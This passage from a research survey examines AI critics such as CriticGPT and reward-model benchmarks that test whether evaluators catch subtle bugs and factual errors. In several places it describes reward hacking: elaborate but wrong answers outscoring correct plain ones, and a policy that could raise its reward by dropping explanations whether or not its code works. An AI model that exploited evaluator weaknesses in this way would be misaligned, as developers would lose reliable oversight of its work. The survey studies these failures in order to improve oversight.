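CriticGPT quotes parts of the code and comments on each. Critiques with more comments catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. After PPO training, the critic made few false claims but left out real problems, so McAleese and colleagues added a search step called Force Sampling Beam Search.

The search forces the model to begin a critique with a quotation and samples four continuations. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two. It removes the end of each, forces another quotation, and samples four new continuations from each. After four rounds there are $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ critiques. The search then returns the one with the highest value of

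$$r(\text{critique}) + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. The following example with invented scores shows how the bonus changes the choice.

| Quoted passages | Score, $r$ | Total at $\lambda = 0$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.2$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
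| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

The bonus is the same whether the comment on a passage is true or false, so only the reward model's score counts against a hallucinated bug. A larger bonus lets critiques with weaker comments win if they cover more passages. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus values, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two to five quoted passages, and used the setting that averaged four for most results. Since the search uses the reward model's scores to choose one critique out of 28, it also favours false claims that this model tends to overrate.

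The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting brought their rate of false claims as low as CriticGPT's. Training the critic therefore improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false claims, and the bonus selects a point on it. Nobody knows which point is best for labelling data. To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect labels and train a policy for each setting, which was too expensive.

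Even with these measures, "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as still quite high. In its review of the "/safedir" function, for example, CriticGPT found the security hole but also objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the task had not asked for a way to write to them.

### The comparison with paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult documentation, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could also decline tasks, and declined 4% of them. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

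CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although ChatGPT had only a prompt and no special training as a critic. Raters also preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and because some of the bugs were very hard to spot. They think better human reviewers surely exist. The comparison is a fair test of the people who were labelling ChatGPT's data, but it doesn't show that models review code better than experts do.

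"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also compares the effect of critic training with the effect of model size, using critics of several sizes. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs even without critic training. Extrapolating this trend, the paper estimates that a model without critic training would need about 30 times more pre-training computation to match CriticGPT. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

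The results are closer on natural bugs. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the same 63% preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. Both figures are correct, because the two comparisons happened to give nearly the same number.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first | 69% interval |
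|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction. The more usual 95% interval for the first row would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split.

On natural bugs, CriticGPT beat contractors and ChatGPT by the same margin, so raters probably liked the contractors' and ChatGPT's critiques about equally. This assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs, since the table includes no direct comparison of the two. On planted bugs, ChatGPT's critiques were far ahead of the contractors'. Much of the models' lead over people therefore seems to depend on the kind of bug.

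These percentages measure how often raters preferred one critique to another overall, not the share of bugs caught. OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time" also refers to preferences between critiques.

### From planted to natural bugs

The comparison on natural bugs favours human reviewers, because a person had already found every one of those bugs. The change in the results therefore doesn't by itself mean that training on planted bugs fails to carry over to natural ones. The set also excludes errors that raters overlooked, which are the ones they would most need a critic to find. CriticGPT did find problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless, which is some evidence that it also helps with overlooked errors.

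A more direct test compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT on both planted and natural bugs. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT's advantage was larger on planted bugs. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. So the choice of planted bugs can make a critic miss types of error it would otherwise catch.

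However, the version of ChatGPT in this comparison was trained on much more data than CriticGPT. Compared with a version trained with a similar amount of data and computation, CriticGPT made fewer false claims on natural bugs and found more of the real problems. The search step made its critiques more comprehensive on both natural and planted bugs. Training on planted bugs carries over to natural ones, but the benefit is smaller and varies across types of error.

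*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, tested an AI checker on both planted and existing mistakes. The checker found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes. It did best on those in formulas, finding 66.7%, and worse on those in running text, finding 55.9%. In 60 unaltered papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%.

These figures don't give the recall on natural errors, because nobody knows how many the 60 papers contained. If the checker found 60% of them, the papers contained about 440 mistakes, and if it found 40%, they contained about 660. The precision figure is encouraging, because it shows that a checker can find hundreds of genuine mistakes without producing mostly false alarms. But only the planted mistakes provide any evidence of how many it overlooked.

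Omissions can also be hard to catch because there is no faulty text to point to. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The model in Saunders and colleagues' study mostly complained about omissions, but it could compare each summary with the source text, whereas a reviewer has to work out from the paper alone that something is missing. CriticGPT may have a similar weakness, since its critiques consist of comments on quoted code, and a missing check has no line to quote.

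McAleese and colleagues note other ways their test set differs from real programming. Their programs were usually short, and the critic never had to search a project with many files. They also did not study bugs that are spread over many lines and can't easily be described in one place.

### People and models find different problems

On larger projects, models and people often disagree about what to report. *PROBE* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which AI coding agents search whole code repositories for bugs, and their findings are compared with the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. The best of ten models found only 20.8% of those bugs. An independent panel of language models judged most of the agents' other findings to be real bugs too. The panel may share some of the agents' mistakes, so its judgment is weaker evidence than confirmation by the maintainers.

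The agents mostly found local faults such as wrong arithmetic, wrong comparisons and unusual values that the code didn't handle. The bugs that maintainers fixed were more often incomplete handling of inputs or errors in a library's public functions. Local faults are the easiest bugs for a contractor to plant in a short program, so high recall on planted bugs may partly reflect a match between what people like to plant and what models are good at finding.

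The overlap between people and models is small in ordinary code review too. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 proposed changes to Java and Python projects. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the reviewers' comments. It raised many other issues, of which about 40% were meaningful. Many of the human comments concern code quality rather than bugs, so the 10% does not measure ChatGPT's recall on bugs. It does show that a model's review is a poor predictor of what a human reviewer will object to.

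In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several of them praised the AI reviews for checking a paper's code. One wrote that the human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviews surpassed them only in checking the code. Another credited an AI review with noticing a problem the human reviewers had missed. These individual comments don't establish a rate, but they are a reason to expect that a person and a model together would find more than either does alone.

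### Reviewers with a critic's help

McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept a comment as it was or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The resulting critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone.

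At a similar rate of false claims, the team's critiques covered more of the real problems than critiques from the models alone at any search setting. Most of the improvement seems to come from people removing false comments, since they rarely added anything. Raters preferred the team's critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's. The intervals for the two rates overlap, so the votes don't show whether raters liked the team's critiques or CriticGPT's more.

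A controlled experiment with professional developers gave a less favourable result. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and compared three sets of 24 reviews: those that developers wrote from scratch, those that began with a review by ChatGPT, and those that began with a list of all the planted issues, which the developers believed had been generated automatically. ChatGPT's reviews covered an average of 42% of the planted issues, but developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone.

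Apparently the developers found few planted issues that ChatGPT had missed. They kept 89% of its comments on average and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, while those written from scratch covered 484. The assisted reviews reported more issues, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the additional issues were mostly minor. The serious bugs that ChatGPT missed included a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

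The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect. Given the standard error that Tufano and colleagues report, the assisted developers' odds of finding a planted issue could have been anywhere from half to twice the other developers' odds. Most of the planted issues were weaknesses in structure or documentation, and only about a quarter to a third were functional defects. Still, the narrower search fits McAleese and colleagues' findings, since their contractors also added few comments to a pre-filled review. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has written their own. The complete lists didn't save time either, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

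In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking a model's factual claims, and it made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The researchers also combined human ratings with a model's ratings, using the model's confidence to decide between them, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. This suggests that developers can sometimes benefit from a critique without showing it to the rater.

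Helping programmers find a bug also differs from helping them fix it. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who debugged code with and without a language model. Those without one solved more tasks correctly and fewer incorrectly, but the results were too coarse to conclude that using the model hurt performance.

### From better critiques to better labels

For RLHF, a critique is useful only if it helps the rater choose the better answer. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques do this, using programming competition problems where a test suite could determine the right choice. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running any code. Some of them also saw a critique of each solution, but the critiques did not help significantly.

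The researchers suspect that the comparison was lopsided. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so they sampled many solutions to get one that passed, but they usually sampled only one critique for each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search step, and a later one might have done better. But this was their only experiment that measured whether raters chose correctly, and it used problems that were difficult for people, which is when they most need help.

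Results were somewhat better on exam questions. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), people working alone answered 43.75% of difficult school mathematics questions correctly. Most of the improvement came from showing them two worked solutions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised accuracy to 68.75%. Adding two critiques by the model raised it to 70.31%, a gain of only one question in 64, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.62%. On an English test with a smaller model, the first set of critiques helped more, raising accuracy from 59.38% to 67.19%.

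No experiment with CriticGPT tested whether training on the improved labels produces a better policy. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal test but found it too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels and that better labels lead to a better policy. They note that this assumption could fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce others, and a consistent bias in the labels may do more harm than the random mistakes it replaces. OpenAI adds that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated bug.

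Such a bias is plausible when many raters use the same critic. If they all start from its review and look mainly at the lines it mentions, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did, they are likely to miss the same errors. The critic may then help each rater notice more errors but reduce the benefit of having several raters.

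## Benchmarks of reward models on subtle errors

Testing a critic takes a lot of human work because people have to read its critiques, whereas a program can measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy by comparing scores. The response pairs are hard to build, and how researchers build them largely determines what the accuracy means.

The easiest way to build a benchmark pair is to have a strong language model write the good answer and a weak one write the bad answer. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as typical of early benchmarks such as RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024), which became the most widely used. But a strong model's answers tend to be longer, better organised and more neatly formatted, so a reward model can recognise them by style without noticing a single error.

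Some reward models did well on RewardBench but badly on harder pairs. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built to test subtle errors. SteerLM-RM-70B scores 88.8% on RewardBench but 52.5% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. ArmoRM, which Razin, Shang and their colleagues used to define true quality in their experiments, scores 90.4% on RewardBench but 67.7% on RM-Bench, and only 53.1% on RM-Bench's code questions. The two benchmarks use different questions, so style may not explain the whole difference.

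### Two answers from one model

In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair about facts, mathematics or code. For the factual pairs, Liu and colleagues took 519 questions about the world from an existing chat benchmark and had GPT-4o answer them. They then had it add errors to its own answers, using a prompt with 23 worked examples because it otherwise tends to avoid writing falsehoods. One example adds a non-existent "middle cruciate ligament" to the human knee. People checked the results and kept the 183 pairs in which the original answer was correct and the altered copy contained an error.

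The code pairs contain natural errors made by GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues had it attempt each programming task several times, used unit tests to separate the working solutions from the faulty ones, and kept one of each for 228 tasks. One task requires a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero. The faulty solution uses Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it handles 15.5 correctly but turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15. The longer version of the faulty answer also includes the false claim that `round` behaves as the task requires.

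Liu and colleagues then produced each answer in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a plain detailed version, then summarise that version to get a concise one. Each of the three versions of the correct answer can be compared with each of the three versions of the wrong answer, which gives nine comparisons per question.

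| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The easy score is the average accuracy over the three cells where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The hard score is the average over the three cells where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and the normal score is the average over the three where the styles match. A reward model that scored answers only on style, always favouring the more elaborate one, would get 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. A model that scored answers only on correctness would get the same accuracy on all three.

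Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the scores that one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66.

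The effect of these gaps in training can be calculated from the formula for the best possible policy. With a penalty weight of $\tau = 0.1$, the lead of 0.01 would multiply the odds of the correct answer by only 1.1, while the gap of −0.18 would multiply its odds against the longer wrong answer by 0.17.

### Style against substance

The leading reward model in 2024 was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with an overall score of 70.1%.

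| Kind of question | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (factual errors) | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 69.5% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 60.6% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 54.5% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| All | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |

The safety pairs raise the overall result considerably, but the differences they test are not subtle: whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, or a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Without them, the average falls to 61.5% and the hard score to 31.0%. When a wrong answer about facts, mathematics or code had the more elaborate style, the best reward model of the time scored it above the correct answer about two times in three.

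The model ranked 80% of the factual pairs correctly when the styles matched, so it could often detect a planted factual error, but style usually outweighed the error when the two conflicted. On code, it was right only 56.9% of the time even when the styles matched. With 228 tasks, the standard error is up to about 3 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of correctness and style, assuming that correctness adds a fixed amount $a$ to the log-odds of ranking a pair correctly and that the more elaborate style adds or subtracts $b$. The easy score then has log-odds $a + b$ and the hard score $a - b$. This gives $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1.8$ for factual errors, and $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.0$ for code. Removing the style effect completely would therefore help a lot with factual errors, but the reward model would still rarely detect bugs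 in code.

In the two detailed styles of the factual pairs, the wrong answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones on average, so a preference for longer answers slightly lowers even the normal score. In the code pairs, correct and wrong answers are nearly equal in length.

### A good hard score can also come from bias

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and some scored higher on hard pairs than on easy ones. One model got 64.7% of the hard mathematics pairs right, 50.6% of the normal ones and 38.0% of the easy ones. Its normal score is close to chance, which shows that it could not tell correct mathematics from incorrect. It favoured the plainer answer, which is always the correct one in a hard pair.

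InternLM2-20B-Reward is a better example of resistance to style. In mathematics, it scored 64.9% on easy pairs, 68.2% on normal ones and 67.4% on hard ones. This resistance did not extend to code, where its score fell from 76.3% on easy pairs to 37.1% on hard ones. An attempt to remove style bias has succeeded only if the easy and hard scores move closer together without a drop in the normal score.

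OffsetBias is a reward model trained on data designed to counteract known biases. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, instead of a single score. The two models' hard scores in 2024 were as follows.

| Reward model | Chat, hard | Mathematics, hard | Code, hard | All four domains, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 46.6% |
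| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 39.3% | 48.3% | 27.1% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1% | 43.0% | 48.5% | 56.1% |

OffsetBias did much better than Skywork's model on mathematics and slightly better on facts, but no better on code. Nemotron had the best hard score on code of the three, but that score was no better than chance. Nemotron is also more than 40 times larger than the other two, so its lead may not come from its separate ratings. Liu and colleagues plotted its correctness rating against its verbosity rating and found that correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. A separate correctness rating removes style from the score only if the model can judge correctness.

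Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of learning from the same preference data. An ordinary reward model has an extra output that returns the score. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy on the ranked pairs directly, and the trained policy can then serve as a reward model. Apart from a constant factor and a term that is the same for all answers to a question, its score is

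$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This measures how much more likely the answer $y$ has become compared with the reference model from before training. Text to which any fluent model would assign high probability doesn't score higher for that reason, because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels the effect.

For each of four training datasets, the DPO models scored 2 to 5 points higher overall than ordinary reward models trained on the same data. Without the reference model in the denominator, they did worse than the ordinary ones. Their normal scores rose for all four datasets, but their hard scores rose for only three and fell from 45.4% to 25.4% for the fourth.

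The choice of dataset mattered more than the method. Among the ordinary reward models in this comparison, hard scores ranged from 49.7% for the one trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, to 15.5% for the one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. The rater model from the section on theory predicts a similar result.

### Making the model name the difference

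Chen and colleagues tried to reduce style bias with RightDiff, a generative reward model that writes out an evaluation before choosing between two answers. It lists the differences between the answers and marks each as material, such as an error of fact or reasoning, or immaterial, such as extra length or decorative formatting that the question didn't ask for. It then derives criteria from the material differences, applies them to both answers, and picks a winner.

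A language model that writes criteria with both answers in its input may choose criteria that favor the answer it initially preferred. To produce training examples, Chen and colleagues therefore used a larger model in separate steps and gave it only the question and the list of differences between the answers when it wrote the criteria. They discarded examples whose verdict disagreed with the existing preference label or whose quotations did not appear in the answers.

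After training on 50,000 of these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y^*] \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{(i,j) \in \sigma} s_{ij}$$

The first factor is 1 if the chosen answer $\hat y$ matches the label $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the number of differences and criteria in a reference list taken from the larger model's evaluation. A small judge model matches each of the trained model's claims with at most one item on this list. The score $s_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, measures how well claim $i$ matches item $j$. If the list has four items and the model finds two of them exactly, its reward is 0.5 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only the first $K$ claims count, so listing dozens of extra differences does not raise the reward.

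This should make it harder for the trained model to earn a reward by favouring the longer answer and inventing reasons. But the reference list comes from a larger language model, and the filters check that model's verdicts and quotations, not whether each difference is a real error. The trained model also gets no reward for finding a bug that the larger model missed.

The 8-billion-parameter version of RightDiff scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, with 73.1% on factual errors, 75.9% on mathematics and 63.2% on code. Five other generative reward models of the same size and Qwen3 family scored between 66.2% and 74.4%, so the newer base model does not explain the whole result. Three of them scored higher on code, with a best score of 66.6%. RightDiff's overall score is the highest in the comparison but not necessarily a record, because the comparison leaves out some strong competitors, including the Skywork-Reward-V2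 series from 2025.

Chen and colleagues compare the models by their average scores in each subject, which combine easy, normal and hard pairs. The higher averages could come from less style bias or from better detection when the styles match. Either would be useful, but the averages alone don't show how much style bias has decreased.

### One correct answer among four

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to lower the score a reward model can get by guessing. On most questions, the model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and it succeeds only if the correct answer gets the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because of this format.

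The score converts only roughly into pairwise accuracy, because a reward model fails a question whether one, two or three wrong answers outscore the correct one. A score of 87% therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 87% and 96%.

The 475 factuality questions come from real conversations between people and chatbots. Nine language models wrote the answers, some ordinary and some deliberately flawed. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels to group the answers into sets of four. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set and dropped the sets where it disagreed with GPT-4o, which removed about 30% of them. They also checked a sample by hand.

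In one set, the question is how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One wrong answer mentions a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another claims that each team in a Test match plays at least four innings. Both errors appear deep in answers that otherwise look like ordinary explanations of the game.

The highest factuality scores in 2025 were 87.2% for LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a language model trained to evaluate answers, and 84.6% for both its Llama version and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. With 475 questions, the 2.6-point difference could be due to chance. Skywork's earlier model, which led RM-Bench in 2024, scored 69.9%. The new Skywork model is the same size and also belongs to the Llama family, so reward models had improved on errors of this kind.

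But a high score mostly shows that a reward model notices errors that GPT-4o and Claude could already find, because the labels depend on those two models agreeing. If both overlooked an error, the answer containing it could be labelled correct, and a reward model that noticed the error would be marked wrong. The benchmark also leaves out questions on which the two models disagreed, which are probably some of the most difficult. RM-Bench's labels have a firmer basis, since people checked its factual pairs and unit tests decided its code pairs.

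Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer in every set that remained, yet it scored only 73.3% as a judge on the same sets. For the labels, it was told to find the most accurate answer, whereas as a judge it was told to choose the best one or rate each from 1 to 10. Chance accounts for some of the difference, because the filter kept only sets on which Claude had happened to agree with the label. But it also seems that a model can identify the accurate answer when asked about accuracy and pass over it when asked about general quality, which is what most judge prompts ask about.

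Malik and colleagues also tried building the questions with only natural errors, only prompted ones, or both. Reward models found the natural errors hardest to detect, but the final benchmark uses both kinds because natural errors alone would have yielded too few questions. The published scores therefore probably somewhat overstate how many of a policy's own factual errors a reward model would penalise.

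One study trained 120 reward models and found that the choice of training data matters for detecting factual errors. Among models built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the best one trained on preference data from the Tulu project scored 74.3% on factuality, while the best one trained on Skywork's data scored 62.9%. The order reversed on questions about whether an answer stays on topic, with 71.3% for the Tulu data and 93.7% for Skywork's. A reward model with a good overall score may therefore be poor at detecting false claims.

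Malik and colleagues also had reward models score answers from eight language models and compared the rankings. Reward models tended to rank the answers of the model they were built from, or of its relatives, higher than other reward models did. This bias was small, but developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same base model.

### Wrong proofs that look right

Mathematical proofs written in Lean 4, a programming language for proofs, avoid the problem of uncertain labels because Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of Lean 4 proofs built from competition problems. Developers of theorem provers can already use the checker's result as a reward, but a nearly finished proof gets the same zero as a hopeless one. A learned reward model could give partial credit if it can tell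 good proofs from bad.

The wrong proofs are of five kinds, with 50 pairs for each:

- a single small change to a correct proof, such as using the wrong one of two similar assumptions;
- a failed proof by a theorem-proving model, with added comments that present the faulty steps as correct;
- a Python program in place of a Lean proof, which may compute the right number but proves nothing;
- a typical mistake of theorem-proving models, such as a rule applied where it does not fit;
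- a long and sophisticated-looking proof with a flaw in it.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the changes, comments, programs and new proofs. Except for the Python programs, Ulusan and colleagues kept a wrong proof only if Lean could parse it but the checker rejected it for more than a trivial mistake.

Many of the published scores are below 50%, but 50% is not the chance level here. A model that compares two proofs side by side must choose the correct one in both orders of presentation, so choosing at random each time scores 25% and always choosing the first proof scores 0%. A model that rates each proof separately must give the correct one a strictly higher rating. Ties count as failures under this rule from Ulusan and colleagues, so a model that rated every proof the same would score 0%. Malik and colleagues noticed that language models often give ties when they rate answers on a short scale, and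 their benchmark, RewardBench 2, gives half a point for a two-way tie.

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models do no better than guessing. However, 17 of the 26 models score above 25% in direct comparison, though several only barely. Their figures on presentation order can be used to work out how the models fail.

| Model | Correct proof in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Depends on the order | Average accuracy in one order |
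|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 11.6% | 48.7% | 64% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4% | 34.0% | 21.6% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4% | 4.7% | 85.9% | 52% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-8B | 0.4% | 84.8% | 14.8% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 rarely chose the wrong proof in both orders. In most of its failures, it changed its choice when the proofs swapped places. If a developer ran it once in each order and averaged the verdicts, these cases would produce ties, which weaken a training signal without reversing it. Selene, a model trained to judge answers, has a higher strict score than GPT-5.2, but it chose the wrong proof in both orders three times as often. GPT-5.2 might therefore be the better judge for training.

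The model in the last row, which its developers trained to write proofs, probably often gave no usable verdict, which the scoring seems to have counted as wrong. To actually choose the wrong proof in both orders 85% of the time, it would have to be very good at recognising correct proofs. Missing verdicts may also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0%. These two results are therefore weak evidence of whether such models can detect errors. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B evidently did give verdicts, but it nearly always chose the proof that came first.

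By kind of error, the shares of pairs judged correctly in both orders were as follows.

| Kind of error | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | LMUnit-72B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 32% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 40% | 44% | 24% | 34% |
| Python program | 72% | 38% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Typical mistake | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
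| Long flawed proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 22% | 2% |

With only 50 pairs of each kind, a standard error can reach 7 points, so small differences mean little. The models trained as judges almost always rejected a Python program, which requires only recognising the language. On long flawed proofs they did worse than chance, and CompassJudger was right in 2% of the pairs. As in the hard pairs of RM-Bench, they tended to choose an elaborate wrong answer over a plainer correct one. Ulusan and colleagues say in their discussion that most of the frontier models scored 94 to 100% on the Python programs, but their results by kind of error show scores of only 38 to 72% for these models.

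LMUnit, which had the highest factuality score on RewardBench 2, recognised only about a third of the small changes. Detecting a false claim in prose evidently takes different skills from detecting a wrong assumption in a proof. Claude Opus 4.5's lead also calls for some caution, because the model wrote most of the errors it had to find.

### Trained reward models and general judges

Language-model judges have an advantage in mathematics and code, where they can work through a problem before they decide. On RewardBench 2's mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8%, compared with 77.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on RM-Bench's code, GPT-4o scored 63.6%, compared with 56.9% for the best of the reward models that return only a number.

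For factual errors, general ability helped less. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% on the factuality questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%. Both scored below Skywork's reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters and outputs a score without generating any text. Malik and colleagues used only prompting for these judges and reported the better result from two prompts for each. LMUnit, which they also list as a judge, was trained specifically for evaluation. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

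A trained reward model also takes much less compute to run, which matters when a training run produces millions of answers. A developer can combine the two by training a model to reason before it gives a verdict, as in the generative reward models that Chen and colleagues compared. Reasoning can expose a wrong calculation but cannot supply a fact the model does not know. The best of these models on mathematics, JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B, scored 86.4% on RM-Bench but only 54.2% on factual errors.

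### What accuracy on pairs leaves out

Pairwise accuracy does not measure false alarms. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer to an easy question 6 points and the wrong one 5, and the correct answer to a difficult question 2 points and the wrong one 1. It ranks both pairs correctly. But a developer who discarded all answers below 3 points would reject the correct answer to the difficult question and keep the wrong answer to the easy one. Any other threshold would also make at least one mistake. To measure a false-alarm rate, researchers must fix a threshold and calculate the share of correct answers that fall below it.

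In training, a reward model also has to score groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, which benchmarks that pair one correct answer with one wrong answer don't test. If every answer in a group is correct, differences in style may decide which ones training favours. Malik and colleagues test part of this with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these questions if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2% and LMUnit's Llama version scored 90.6%.

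Benchmarks also don't measure how a reward model scores answers from a policy trained to maximise its scores. The wrong answers in these benchmarks come from models that had no access to the reward model under test. A policy in training can find weaknesses that the benchmark pairs don't cover. This is one reason to expect benchmark scores to predict reinforcement learning results less well than best-of-N results, as Malik and colleagues found.

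Liu and colleagues found one such weakness in a reward model that strongly favoured answers containing only code, with no explanation. Their style matrix varies length and Markdown but not whether an answer includes an explanation, so this preference did not systematically affect the scores. A policy trained against that reward model could raise its reward by leaving out explanations, whether or not its code worked.

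## Checking code against hidden tests

Hidden tests let researchers measure both a critic's recall on natural errors and its false-alarm rate. A model writes programs, researchers run the tests to identify the faulty ones, and a critic judges each program without seeing the tests. The false-alarm rate is the share of passing programs that the critic flags as faulty.

Zhaohe Dong used this design in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the source of the two rates in the earlier example on counting catches. Dong took 540 short Python tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks that add many tests to older programming exercises. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the older tests and wrote two programs for each task. Of the 1,080 programs, Dong discarded the 60 that failed these visible tests. Another 110 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The remaining 910 passed everything,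 and Dong drew 150 of them at random to measure false alarms.

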